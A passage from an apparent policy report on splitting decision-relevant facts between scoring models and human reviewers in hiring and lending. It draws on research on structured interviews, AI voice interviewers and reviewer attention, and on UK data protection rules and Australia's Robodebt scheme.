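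Dividing the work between two people adds a second salary and a delay at each handover, and it can lose the information that made a human reviewer worth having. The person who telephones the painter hears how readily she answers and can ask which hospital she was in. A colleague who reads the notes the next day gets only what the caller thought worth writing down, and must call her again to ask anything else.

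## Deciding which features go to the model and which to the reviewer

To give reviewers separate evidence, an organisation has to decide whether each relevant fact should go to the model, the reviewer, both or neither.

### A procedure in six steps

1. List the facts that should change the decision. Start from what the job or the loan requires, not from the columns in the database. Cross out any fact that would leave the decision the same whatever the answer.
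2. Ask five questions about each fact. Does the organisation record it reliably? Do enough past cases include it for a model to learn what it means? Is it lawful to use? Can people easily fake it? What does it cost to collect?
3. Assign the fact to the model, the reviewer, both or neither.
4. Tell the reviewer what the model lacks.
5. Try out the allocation on a few hundred cases.
6. Reassign facts in light of the results, and again whenever the model changes.

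A fact that is reliable, common, lawful to use and hard to fake should normally go to the model, which will weigh it the same way every time. The reviewer should get facts that are rare or that mean little without a follow-up question. Facts that are expensive to collect also tend to go to the reviewer, because an organisation can afford to collect them for only a few people and a model can learn little from a mostly empty column. Both the model and the reviewer should get any fact that the reviewer needs to make sense of her own information.

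Getting enough past cases can be hard when a feature is rare. Suppose 30% of an employer's recruits leave within a year, and the employer wants to know the rate among recruits with a particular background. Estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 320 recruits with that background. If one recruit in 500 has it, the employer needs records on about 160,000 recruits.

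### A hiring example

A hypothetical lift repair company receives 2,000 applications for 40 technician jobs. A model scores the applications, and a hiring manager reviews them.

| Feature | Reliable record? | Enough past cases? | Lawful to use? | Easy to fake? | Costly to collect? | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade qualification | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Both |
| Years of repair work | Mostly | Yes | If the job needs it | Somewhat | No | Model |
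| Score on a supervised fault-finding test | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Somewhat | Model |
| Experience with unusual machinery | Only in the text of the CV | No | Yes | Not under questioning | Somewhat | Reviewer |
| Former supervisor's account of safety habits | No | No | Yes | Somewhat | Yes | Reviewer, for finalists |
| Reason for a long career gap | No | No | With care | Yes | Somewhat | Reviewer, if the applicant offers it |
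| Writing quality of the covering letter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Neither |
| Home postcode | Yes | Yes | Risky | Somewhat | No | Neither |

The unusual machinery might be the moving stage of a theatre. Someone who maintained one for ten years probably knows a lot about hoists and brakes, but the company has never hired anyone with that background, so the model has no records of similar hires to learn from. The manager can recognize that the experience is relevant and ask a few technical questions.

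Speaking to a former supervisor takes about 20 minutes, or 667 hours for all applicants and 27 hours for 80 finalists. The company has a legitimate reason to consider where technicians live, because they answer night calls. Asking applicants whether they can reach the depot within 45 minutes gives the model a better feature than their postcode, and one less likely to be a proxy for ethnic group. The manager can invite an explanation of career gaps, but British employers generally may not ask about health before offering a job.

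The manager gets a short note with each score, listing what the score covers (qualification, years of repair work, test result and journey time) and what it leaves out. Without the note, she might give an applicant extra credit for long experience that the score already reflects. A later part of this report describes experiments on whether such notes change what reviewers do.

In the pilot, the manager records her decision before and after she learns each reviewer-only fact. If the 80 calls to supervisors change ten decisions, that is 2.7 hours of calls for each changed decision. A changed decision is not necessarily better, but the company can easily drop a fact that never changes one, which spares applicants from disclosing it. Other facts will move to the model. If many applicants have worked on ships' engines and the manager always counts it in their favour, the company can add a tick-box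 to the form and let the model learn how much weight to give that experience.

### The argument for giving the model everything

Someone persuaded by Meehl might object that step 3 concedes too much to the reviewer. The objection has three premises:

1. More information never makes an optimal predictor worse.
2. Software can encode most of what a reviewer knows.
3. People add noise when they combine information.

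It concludes that every usable fact should go to the model, and that the reviewer should leave the model's recommendation alone.

Premise 1 is true, since marginal value is never negative. But a real model trained on few cases can fit coincidences in its training data, and extra features add more of them. Developers can test the model on cases it was not trained on and remove any feature that makes it worse, so the premise is close enough to true for a well-tested model. The premise concerns only accuracy, not whether the organisation may hold the information.

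The evidence for premise 3 is strong, as the Pennsylvania parole interviews showed, but it concerns how people *combine* facts, and someone still has to find them. Dawes and colleagues drew this distinction when they proposed adding doctors' bedside observations to the formula. On their view, the lift company's manager should still call the supervisors, then enter what she learns and accept the new score.

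That would work for safety habits, which the company could rate from one to five for every finalist, but not for the theatre engineer. Most of the dispute is therefore about premise 2 and whether a person who asks the right question can make up for knowing less overall.

### A few well-chosen facts against many fixed ones

A model takes the same inputs from everyone, while an interviewer can ask one applicant about ships and another about a career gap. Iakovlev and Liang (2024), in *The Value of Context*, calculate the value of that flexibility. In their setup, each person is described by a set of yes-or-no facts, which determine the quantity to estimate, such as ability. The algorithm gets a large share of the facts, the same ones for everybody. The human evaluator gets a smaller share, but in the most favourable version these are the facts that best serve the person being evaluated. The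 value of context is how much better off that person is with this evaluator than with one who has only the standard facts, such as work history.

Iakovlev and Liang prove that the average value of context falls towards zero as the number of facts grows, if nobody knows in advance what the non-standard facts mean. With 14 such facts, a human who can take in 10% of them learns one, and an algorithm that takes in 90% learns 12. The human has to average over the 8,192 possible combinations of the other 13, so her estimate for one person hardly differs from her estimate for anyone else. The algorithm averages over only four combinations. A longer list also gives the human more facts to choose from, but that advantage grows far more slowly than the number of combinations.

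Under mild conditions on what people gain from the evaluation, 14 facts are enough for someone who wants an accurate evaluation to prefer the algorithm. The value of context vanishes even for the person who benefits from it most, and even when people choose strategically what to reveal. Some people should still prefer the human, such as a risk-averse worker whose pay will equal the evaluation. This is because the human knows less about them and so gives a less extreme estimate, not because her judgement is better.

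The proof depends heavily on nobody knowing what the extra facts mean, and Iakovlev and Liang show when it no longer holds. Context can be very valuable if only about ten non-standard facts matter for a job and an applicant can cover them all in an interview, or if the meaning of a fact is already known. In their example, a patient who lived near Chernobyl in 1986 knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease. The house painter's hospital stay is such a fact, because anyone can understand how an illness interrupts a self-employed person's income.

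The result is a good reason to give the model the many facts whose significance is unclear, and it is compatible with having a reviewer ask about a few whose significance is plain. It doesn't cover a reviewer who also has the model's score, because the comparison is between a human and an algorithm working separately. Iakovlev and Liang also set aside human bias and any facts the algorithm is not allowed to have.

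### Models that read letters and transcripts

Iakovlev and Liang assume that a person can't give an algorithm any information its designers did not make an input, which was true of older scoring models but isn't true of language models. An applicant can write whatever she likes in a letter, and a language model will process all of it, including a sentence about theatre stages that no designer anticipated.

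Research on radiology reports gives some idea of how far this has gone. ComplLLM, the system that Guo and colleagues built in 2026, extracts from doctors' written reports the kind of information that their 2025 work had found X-ray models to lack. It takes an existing recommendation and a text, and returns a short list of findings in the text that the recommendation doesn't already reflect. The training has four stages:

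1. A language model reads the texts, lists the findings that occur in them, such as an enlarged heart, and marks which texts contain each one.
2. A statistical model estimates how the findings and the existing recommendation relate to the outcome.
3. For each case, the software picks the smallest set of findings that would most improve the decision, and a language model learns to reproduce these sets.
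4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the language model for findings that improve on the recommendation. It earns nothing for a finding that isn't in the text, and earns the full reward for returning an empty list when nothing there would help.

To check the method, the researchers built a recommendation that ignored two findings, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them, and tested whether ComplLLM would recover them. They report that it did recover withheld information. They also report better decisions by people in a content-moderation experiment and by another language model judging scientific papers. For the medical task they interviewed two doctors, which can show that the findings look sensible but not that patients would benefit.

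A company could show these findings to its reviewer, or it could feed them into the model and do without the reviewer. Either way, it can no longer safely assume that "context cannot be encoded" when someone has written that context down or said it on a recording.

Rare facts remain a partial exception. ComplLLM discards findings that occur too seldom for a reliable estimate, so it would drop the theatre stage at its first step. A general-purpose language model might still identify the theatre stage as relevant, because its training text includes material about hoists, even if it has no record of the company hiring a stage engineer. The formulas that Meehl studied, by contrast, used only their own data.

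A model can also receive context and make little use of it. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026), people and language models rated the creativity of products from a description, with or without one extra sentence of context. The extra sentence changed people's ratings but had little effect on the models'. Creativity has no correct score, so people may have been wrong to change their ratings, and the result may not apply to job applications. The lift company could run the same test on its own tool by taking 100 old applications, adding a sentence to each that explains a career gap, and checking whether the scores change.

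Premise 2 therefore holds for much of the information already on file, though there is some doubt about how well models use it. The premise fails for facts that nobody has asked about, such as the house painter's hospital stay.

### When to withhold a feature the model could use

Defenders of reviewer-only information usually give four reasons for it: rare cues, the law, manipulation and the value of a separate check. Only two of these are reasons to keep a usable feature from the model.

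Rare cues are a reason to have a reviewer, but not a reason to withhold information from the model. If the model can't learn from the theatre stage, leaving it out doesn't reduce accuracy. If a newer model can learn from it, the company should include it, and the reviewer can still use it too.

Manipulation can make a feature useless to both the model and the reviewer. Suppose half of all applicants are strong, and 70% of the strong ones but only 30% of the weak ones write a good covering letter. A good letter then raises the chance that an applicant is strong from 50% to 70%. Once writing software gives 90% of both groups a good letter, the chance stays at 50%. Dropping the letter from the model then loses no information, and giving it to the manager would only expose her to the same manipulation. She should get an easily faked fact only if she can test it, for example by asking the self-described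 stage engineer how the brakes worked.

The law can justify withholding a feature that would have helped. Data protection law in the UK and the EU requires organisations to limit personal data to what their purpose needs, a principle known as data minimisation. This applies to the reviewer as much as to the model, so an organisation cannot justify collecting unnecessary data by showing it only to a human. The UK's restriction on health data in solely automated decisions does treat the two differently. A lender that keeps hospital stays out of its model because of this restriction loses any accuracy they would have added, but it can recover some of that accuracy if the reviewer uses the information well.

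The fourth reason is that a reviewer who has information the model doesn't use can check the model, but it is easy to underestimate how much accuracy is lost by withholding a feature. In the Bayesian model described earlier, the average squared error is one divided by the total precision. Suppose general knowledge contributes 1 unit of precision and each of four unrelated features contributes another. A model with all four features has an error of 1/5, or 0.20, while a model with three has an error of 1/4, or 0.25, so withholding one feature raises the error by a quarter. A reviewer who combines the fourth feature perfectly with the score only brings the error back to 0.20, and a less skilled reviewer leaves it higher.

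On that calculation, withholding a feature from the model can never improve decisions. Any gain has to come from catching faults that the calculation leaves out, such as a corrupted record or a programming mistake. If withholding a feature causes ten more wrong decisions in every 1,000, and a reviewer who holds it catches six faults that would otherwise have gone through, applicants still face four more wrong decisions per 1,000. An organisation that withholds a useful feature merely to give its reviewer something to do is harming applicants for the sake of its legal position.

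Reserving a second source for the reviewer reduces the model's accuracy much less if the model already uses the same fact from another source. The lift company's model could take the trade qualification from the application form while the manager gets confirmation from the awarding body. The two will nearly always agree, so the model would lose very little accuracy without the confirmation. When they disagree, the manager has found a forgery or a typing error. Software could also make this comparison, and the manager would then be needed only for the mismatches.

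### Reviewers with limited attention

Every fact assigned to the reviewer takes some of her time. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, study a decision-maker who chooses how much attention to give a case by weighing the benefit against the mental effort. A machine then supplies part of the relevant information, accurately and without effort. They prove that this always improves overall accuracy but can make some types of mistakes, such as false positives, more common.

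This could happen at the lift company. Suppose half of its applicants are qualified and 60% of those are also careful workers, so 30% of all applicants are suitable. A manager with no time to look into anyone makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting everyone, which is wrong for 30% of applicants. If software now confirms who is qualified, she makes the fewest mistakes by accepting everyone it confirms, which is wrong for only 20%. But all of those mistakes put unsuitable technicians to work on lifts, whereas before she hired none.

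Boyacı and colleagues also find that the machine can make people work harder when they are most short of time or attention. In the example, a busy manager had little reason to study applications when only 30% were suitable. Among the qualified applicants, 60% are suitable, which is closer to an even chance, so studying an application is more likely to be worth the effort. An employer that expects the model to save its manager's time should measure the time she spends during the pilot, and count wrong acceptances separately from wrong rejections. The guarantee of better accuracy also assumes that the machine's information is correct and that the reviewer spends her attention sensibly, so it does not cover a manager who trusts a mistaken score.

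When the reviewer needs some of the model's features as well as her own, the software can choose a few to show her for each case. In the simulation by Guo and Spiess, choosing features case by case mattered more than how many features people saw. The loss was scaled so that having no information about a home gave a loss of 1. Size was the best single feature to show for every home, and showing it reduced the loss to 0.76. Showing the most useful single feature for each home reduced it to 0.39, about as much as showing the same ten features every time. Showing ten features chosen for each home reduced it to 0.16.

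These figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the algorithm used each home's actual value to select features that moved the simulated buyer towards the right answer. A hiring tool has no data on how an applicant will turn out. The simulation is still a reasonable argument for showing managers what is distinctive about an application instead of the same ten boxes for every applicant. Highlighting also has an advantage over a written summary, because the manager sees real entries from the file that she can verify.

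How the reviewer interprets the selection also matters. If the software highlights long career gaps, an application without that highlight probably has no long gap. Guo and Spiess call a reader who draws this inference sophisticated, and one who takes the highlighted entries at face value naive. They show that a scheme designed for sophisticated readers can badly mislead naive ones, and they recommend designing for naive readers.

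They also consider a reviewer who has private information. For a sophisticated reader, this information can only reduce the average error in reconstructing the file, so a designer who doesn't know what the reviewer knows can safely plan for one who has none. This guarantee does not hold for naive readers, and a manager with hundreds of applications is more likely to be naive. That is another reason to tell her how the software selects what it shows.

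### Barred facts that come back through the reviewer

A fact left out of a model for fairness can still influence the decision through the reviewer, as with the postcodes that Amsterdam left out of Smart Check. The lift company might exclude career gaps from the score because women are more likely to have them, often after having children. But the manager would still see every gap from the job dates on the CVs.

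Suppose the model passes 100 women and 100 men to the manager, and 30 of the women and 10 of the men have a gap. If she rejects half of the people with gaps, she turns away 15 women and 5 men. An audit of the model alone would miss this difference, because the model passed equal numbers of women and men. The company has to compare the results for each group before and after the manager's review.

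It can also give her an extract of the CV without names, dates or addresses, which would be enough for her to ask about unusual machinery. Software that highlights whatever is unusual about an applicant needs the same restriction, because it would otherwise pick out entries such as a foreign school or a six-year gap. Some barred facts are hard to remove, though. A telephone call reveals an accent and often a person's sex and approximate age. A colleague could make the call and pass on only the answers, but dividing the task adds work and loses detail.

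Blocking every sensitive fact would sometimes withhold information the reviewer needs. The house painter's illness shows that her missed payments were a one-off, and an applicant may want the manager to know that she spent two years caring for her father. An organisation can let such an explanation excuse a gap or a missed payment, forbid anyone to count it against the person, and require the reviewer to write down which fact changed her decision. Even then, applicants who would rather keep an illness private will look worse than those who explain.

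## Gathering information from the affected person

No database holds the reason the house painter missed her payments, so a lender that wants to know has to ask her. Asking takes care, because an unstructured conversation can make a prediction less accurate, and demanding an explanation can leave someone having to prove that an organisation's records are wrong.

### Three purposes of contact

An organisation may contact the affected person to correct the record, to learn about circumstances that nobody recorded, or to give the person a hearing. One telephone call can serve all three purposes, but each has different requirements.

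The painter needs to know what is in the record to correct it. If her bank wrongly recorded a payment as missed, she can't point out the error unless the lender tells her which payments it counted. Once she produces a receipt, the lender can fix the entry for both the model and the reviewer.

Unrecorded circumstances are harder, because the painter doesn't know what information the lender is missing. She may talk about her good reputation when the useful fact is that she has left hospital. The lender has to ask the right question, and a reviewer then has to judge how much weight to give the answer.

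A lender owes the affected person a hearing because the decision is about her, whether or not the hearing changes the outcome. Someone with power over the decision has to listen to her and respond. A lender can reasonably drop a factual question that never changes a decision, but it can't deny people a hearing for the same reason when their cases look hopeless.

### Contact before a decision and challenge after it

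UK data protection law provides mainly for contact with the affected person after the decision. For solely automated decisions, Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires safeguards that give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains that making representations means putting forward a point of view about the decision, including any information the organisation may have missed. To do that, a refused loan applicant might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. The organisation has one month to act on a request, or up to three if the case is complex or the person has made several requests.

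Article 22C doesn't apply if a reviewer was meaningfully involved. If a reviewer studied the painter's bank records carefully and refused her without speaking to her, the article would give her no right to make representations, although she would have had that right if software alone had refused her. Other law fills part of this gap. She can ask the lender to correct inaccurate data, and British public bodies have a general duty to act fairly, which often means hearing people before deciding against them.

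The ICO expects many challenges to succeed because the person may be an outlier, whose circumstances differ from those in the model's training data, or because the challenge may expose a poor design choice, such as grouping everyone aged 20 to 39 together. The painter is an outlier, but she could find it hard to say so, since there is no obvious entry to object to in a model that uses hundreds of features.

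Waiting for applicants to contest a refusal takes less staff time than calling everyone before deciding, but it misses most of the people it should help. In the earlier loan example, half of the refused applicants had a one-off cause and were worth lending to, which is 500 people out of 1,000 refusals. If 5% of refused applicants contest the decision, whatever their cause, a reviewer hears from about 25 of those 500. Calling all 1,000 before deciding would reach the rest, but it would take 250 hours at 15 minutes a call.

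A challenge also comes after the organisation has refused. The reviewer knows this and may need a reason to reverse a colleague or a system, rather than just a reason to choose, as she would before the decision. The delay can also harm the applicant. A painter who wanted a loan in April to replace her van may have lost her summer's work by the time her challenge is decided in July.

### Designing the contact

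Suppose the lender decides to call some applicants before it decides. A workable procedure might look like this:

1. **Choose whom to call and when.** The lender calls applicants for whom some plausible answer would change the decision, with a few others mixed in so that a call does not reveal the model's recommendation. The reviewer sees the score only after recording a first judgement.
2. **Say what the lender has used.** The caller explains that the lender has read 12 months of bank records and found missed payments in April and May, that a person will weigh the answers, and that the applicant can reply in writing instead.
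3. **Ask fixed questions about what the model lacks.** Is the record of those two payments right? What caused them? Has the cause ended, and when? What work is booked for the next three months? Is there anything else the lender should consider? The caller can follow up an unclear answer but doesn't go over income and outgoings, which the model already has.
4. **Explain what proof would help.** The applicant can choose among several documents, such as a discharge letter or a customer's confirmation of a booking.
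5. **Record the answers and read them back.** The notes keep the applicant's own words apart from the caller's opinion, and she can correct them.
6. **Respond.** The reviewer notes whether she accepted each point, why, and whether it affected the decision. The applicant receives this in plain language.

Asking applicants whether they want to add anything else gives them a chance to be heard on matters the lender didn't think to ask about. Most answers will contain little that helps predict repayment, which is a reason to put the question last and not to score it.

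The sixth step is the easiest to skip, but without it nobody can tell whether the call affected the decision. The ICO requires organisations to keep records of automated decisions and says these should include any views the person expressed and whether the decision changed as a result.

### Free conversation and fixed questions

The case for fixed questions rests on a long record of poor results from interviews. In 1979 the Texas legislature made a medical school in Houston admit 50 more students, whom the school had first rejected largely because of interviews. By the end of their training and a further year of practice, they had done as well as the students the school had originally chosen. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2012; journal publication 2013) describes this case and reports experiments that tested whether an interview can do harm as well as waste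 time.

In the main experiment, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes, then predicted that student's grades for one semester. They also had the student's earlier grade average and knew that it was the best statistical predictor. Their predictions had a correlation of .31 with the actual grades, compared with .65 for the earlier average alone. Most of them also predicted the grades of a student they had never met, using only background facts and earlier grades, and these predictions were much more accurate, with a correlation of .61.

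After a break halfway through, some interviewees secretly answered at random, choosing yes or no by the first letters of the last two words in each question. The interviews didn't break down, and interviewers who got random answers found them as useful as other interviewers found real ones. Dana and colleagues call this sensemaking, the ability to build a coherent story from almost any answers. They attribute the fall in accuracy to dilution, in which irrelevant details reduce the attention people give to good evidence.

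The evidence that interviews make predictions worse is weaker than the evidence that they don't improve them. In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews, and their predictions were about as accurate with an interview (.28) as without one (.26). Across both experiments combined, predictions were still more accurate without an interview. The interviewers were students, and two-thirds of those in the first experiment could ask only closed questions. Earlier grades were also an unusually good predictor there, so an interview was more likely to reduce accuracy than to improve it.

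The lender's call differs from these interviews because its purpose is to learn a specific fact that the bank records can't show. But a reviewer who gets the answer in two minutes and then chats for ten risks the same dilution. Dana and colleagues recommend not using unstructured interviews for screening, which is good advice for the ten minutes of chat.

Structured interviews, in which the interviewer asks every candidate the same job-related questions and rates the answers on a fixed scale, have a much better record. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, reanalyzed decades of research on how well hiring methods predict job performance. They argued that earlier summaries had overcorrected for the fact that employers only see how the people they hire perform, and they lowered many of the estimates by .10 to .20. Structured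 interviews ranked highest, with an average correlation with performance of .42, against .19 for unstructured interviews. Other psychologists dispute some of the new corrections, though mostly because of their effect on the estimates for intelligence tests.

A correlation of .42 describes an interview used alone, and an organisation with a model needs to know what the interview adds. If the model's score has a correlation of a with performance, the interview a correlation of b, and the two a correlation of r with each other, the best weighted combination reaches R, where

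R² = (a² + b² − 2abr) / (1 − r²)

Suppose the lift company's model has a predictive validity of .40 and its structured interview .42. If their scores have a correlation of only .3, combining them raises validity to .51. If the interviewer goes through the same CV that the model scored, and the correlation is .8, the combined validity is .43, barely better than the interview alone. The interview therefore has to be designed to gather information the model lacks. Much of the research on interviews had no model to compare them with.

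### When a machine asks the questions

A machine can also ask fixed questions. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested this with a recruitment firm in the Philippines that hires customer service staff. Of 67,056 eligible applications, the researchers randomly assigned 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter and 40,103 to one with an AI voice agent, which said at the start that it was an AI. The remaining applicants could choose either kind of interview. Everyone also took a language and reasoning test, and a human recruiter made every hiring decision.

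| Share of all applicants assigned to each interviewer | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The extra hires don't seem to have been worse. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60.1% of those the AI had interviewed were in the job a month after starting, compared with 56.5% of the others. A revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the productivity of the people hired did not fall. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do no better than they did.

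Transcripts suggest that the AI did well because it covered more topics, an average of 6.8 out of 14 compared with 5.5 for the recruiters. This was partly because recruiters more often ended interviews early when an applicant seemed unsuitable. But technical problems affected 7% of the AI's interviews, and 5% of applicants refused to continue talking to it.

Speed, rather than better information, may explain some of the additional starters, because AI interviews took place much sooner and these applicants often apply to several firms at once. The experiment also changed both who conducted the interview and whether the recruiter judging the applicant had taken part in it. Recruiters judged the applicants they had interviewed themselves, but had only a recording and transcript of the AI interviews. A typical step up in the interview score raised the chance of an offer by 9.1 percentage points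 after a human interview and 4.4 points after an AI interview. Once the researchers allowed for other differences, the increases were 10.0 and 7.1 points. After AI interviews, recruiters relied more on the language test. They may have distrusted the AI, or they may have trusted a conversation less when they weren't part of it.

There are good reasons not to apply the result to the house painter. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian himself suggests that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles. Customer service consists largely of talking, so the interview is partly a sample of the work. The paper also discloses that Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

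Still, the experiment weakens a common argument for human reviewers, that only a person can draw out information missing from the records. A machine can now ask why an applicant missed a payment, follow up on a vague answer, and interview all 1,000 refused applicants at a fraction of the cost. The scoring model could then use the transcripts too, so the reviewer would have no information that the model lacked unless the lender withheld some of the answers from the model.

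According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI interview as one of their own. If a lender has a machine call applicants but gives reviewers no more time, the reviewers will skim the transcripts.

The machine's questions also limit what the reviewer can learn. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters who use generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but AI tools were defining the job requirements, writing the scoring guides for interviews and summarising what candidates said. If an AI agent never asks whether the cause of the missed payments has ended, a reviewer who reads every word of the transcript still won't know. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in hiring, notes that an agent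 can converse fluently while asking irrelevant questions or rewarding a way of speaking that has nothing to do with the job. An organisation should have people write the questions, and let the reviewer call the person back when an answer is unclear or incomplete.

Offering applicants a choice of interviewer creates new information about them. In the Philippine experiment, 78% of those offered a choice took the AI, and they had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a person. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes how an employer can treat the choice as a signal. A reviewer who doesn't know whether an applicant chose the interviewer can't hold the choice against them.

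### Whether being heard makes a decision seem fair

According to psychological research that began in the 1970s, letting people speak has value beyond the facts they provide. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, summarise two classic results. In 1977 Robert Folger found that having a say reduced people's sense of injustice even when it didn't improve their outcome. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley found that people judged a procedure fairer if they could speak, even when they spoke too late to change anything, and fairer still if they spoke before the decision. These findings support calling the painter before deciding, even if the call doesn't make the decision more accurate.

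Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether applicants value such rights only because they correct mistakes. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to each choose between eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who decided, what share of qualified people they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, a human option from the start, a human re-review after rejection, and an independent bias audit.

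Offering a re-review raised the chance that someone would choose a system by 15.6 percentage points. The increase was nearly the same whether the system's wrongful rejection rate was 10% or 30%. Re-review could undo more errors at the higher rate, so this suggests that people also wanted it for other reasons. Human involvement in the decision raised the chance by about 27 points, roughly as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

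This fits the idea that people want to be treated properly as well as judged accurately, but it doesn't establish it, because the choices were hypothetical and the re-review cost nothing. Wang and colleagues point out that people may also have doubted that a re-review would work in a system that made so many mistakes. Participants were told that a human would look again, but not whether the applicant could add anything, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about being heard.

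Applicants don't necessarily object to being interviewed by an AI. In the Philippine experiment, applicants who spoke to the AI rated the interview as less natural than those who spoke to a recruiter did, but about as fair. But they knew that a person would make the decision, and only 14% of the applicants invited to the survey completed it. In research interviews, where nothing was at stake, most respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) felt that an AI conversation captured their views better than a standard questionnaire. Those who typed their answers were less enthusiastic than those who chose to speak, and the ratings come only from people who finished.

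These findings are worrying because, if a hearing makes a decision feel fairer without making it better, an organisation can use hearings to get people to accept bad decisions. Job seekers were also not very good at recognising where a human would help. They slightly preferred a system in which a person sees every application to one in which a person sees only those the AI has passed. Only the first system lets a person overturn the AI's wrongful rejections, but the preference for it did not grow with the number of those rejections. An organisation therefore can't use satisfaction scores to show that its hearings work, and needs the records from the sixth step to check whether anyone's answers ever changed a decision.

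### Robodebt and the burden of proof

Asking the affected person for information can also shift the organisation's work onto them. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Software compared the income recipients had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. When the figures didn't match, the government wrote to recipients asking them to explain the difference, often with payslips several years old. If they didn't reply or had no payslips, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and used that average to calculate a debt.

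Averaging annual income can produce debts that people don't owe. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight for which she had reported none.

Officials used to obtain records from employers before claiming that someone owed money. Robodebt instead required people to disprove debts that the government had never established. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. By then it had raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

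The scheme formally gave people a chance to correct the record and supply missing circumstances before the decision, but it was oppressive because of what happened to those who did not respond. An organisation can test its procedure by asking what happens to someone who never opens the letter. The letter offers a real opportunity if the evidence the organisation already holds would justify the decision, but if the decision depends on the person's failure to answer, the organisation has shifted the burden of proof onto the person.

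Silence is usually weak evidence, because people move house, fall ill, or can't face official letters. Suppose one person in ten was overpaid, and 60% of those who were overpaid don't reply to the letter, compared with 40% of those who weren't. Someone who doesn't reply then has a 14% chance of owing money, up from 10%.

The lender's position differs from the Australian government's because the painter is asking it for money, so it can fairly expect her to help show that she will repay. But it shouldn't treat an unanswered call as proof of a lasting problem. It can try again at another time of day and in writing, and if she still doesn't answer, decide on the records as if it had never called. A public body that wants to take something away from someone should find the evidence itself wherever it has the power to.

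### Unequal, false and private answers

Some people explain themselves better than others. In the Philippine interviews, human recruiters were more likely to make offers to applicants who used a richer vocabulary and more complex sentences. That may be reasonable for a telephone job, but it would be unfair in a loan decision. Two painters with the same hospital stay should get the same decision even if one has limited English and gives one-word replies. The reviewer should rate the facts (what happened, when it ended, what supports it), not how well the applicant explained them. It also helps to provide interpreters, accept written replies, let a relative or adviser speak, and send the questions a day ahead.

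False answers can make the call worthless, as happened in the loan example once a third of the applicants with an ongoing problem convincingly claimed a one-off cause. Asking for documents can make the call useful again, even if every applicant with an ongoing problem lies. Suppose only 10% of those applicants can produce a supporting document, while 90% of those with a genuine one-off cause can. The lender then gains 0.15 units per applicant if it approves only people with a document, but loses 0.5 if it believes everyone.

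The figure depends on honest people having the paperwork. If only half of them do, the gain falls to 0.05 and the lender turns away half of the people it called to help. The lender should therefore accept several kinds of document, and ask only for ones that people in that situation normally have. Someone who nursed a parent at home, for example, won't have a discharge letter. When the lender can get confirmation itself with the applicant's permission, it should offer to do so.

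The painter may not want to discuss her health with a lender. The lender only needs to know whether something temporary stopped her from working, between which dates, and whether it is over. She can cover the rest of the letter, including her diagnosis. The reviewer can then record "unable to work in April, evidence seen" and return or delete the copy. If an applicant says more than the lender asked for, the notes the caller reads back to her should include only the relevant part. If she prefers not to answer, the lender should decide using the file, without counting her refusal against her.

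Reviewers may also believe some people more readily than others. A reviewer who hears a familiar accent on the phone may accept an explanation that she would have questioned from someone else, and the log would show only that she accepted one and doubted the other. Fixed questions limit this, because she can't ask one applicant for three documents and another for none. Having an AI ask the questions may also help. In the Philippine survey, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a recruiter. But a person still judged the answers in both groups, so the difference reflects how applicants felt about the interview, not who got the job.

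The lender can check the judgements by having a second reviewer rate a sample of the written answers without seeing the applicant's name or hearing the recording. If the two reviewers agree about most applicants, but the caller was consistently harsher on people from one group, something in the voice influenced her. The lender should also compare how often it asked each group for proof, because an applicant who gives up looking for a document is recorded only as someone who didn't reply.

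## Experiments on how reviewers weigh what the model lacks

A reviewer who has phoned the house painter, seen the hospital letter and believed it still has to decide how far to move from the model's score. If she moves too little, the lender gains nothing from the call. Several research teams have studied this step by controlling what information people have that a model lacks. Most used models that are now old, and many used house prices or product sales, which are easier to check than decisions about people.

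### The average result when people work with AI

The usual starting point is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports each difference in performance as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

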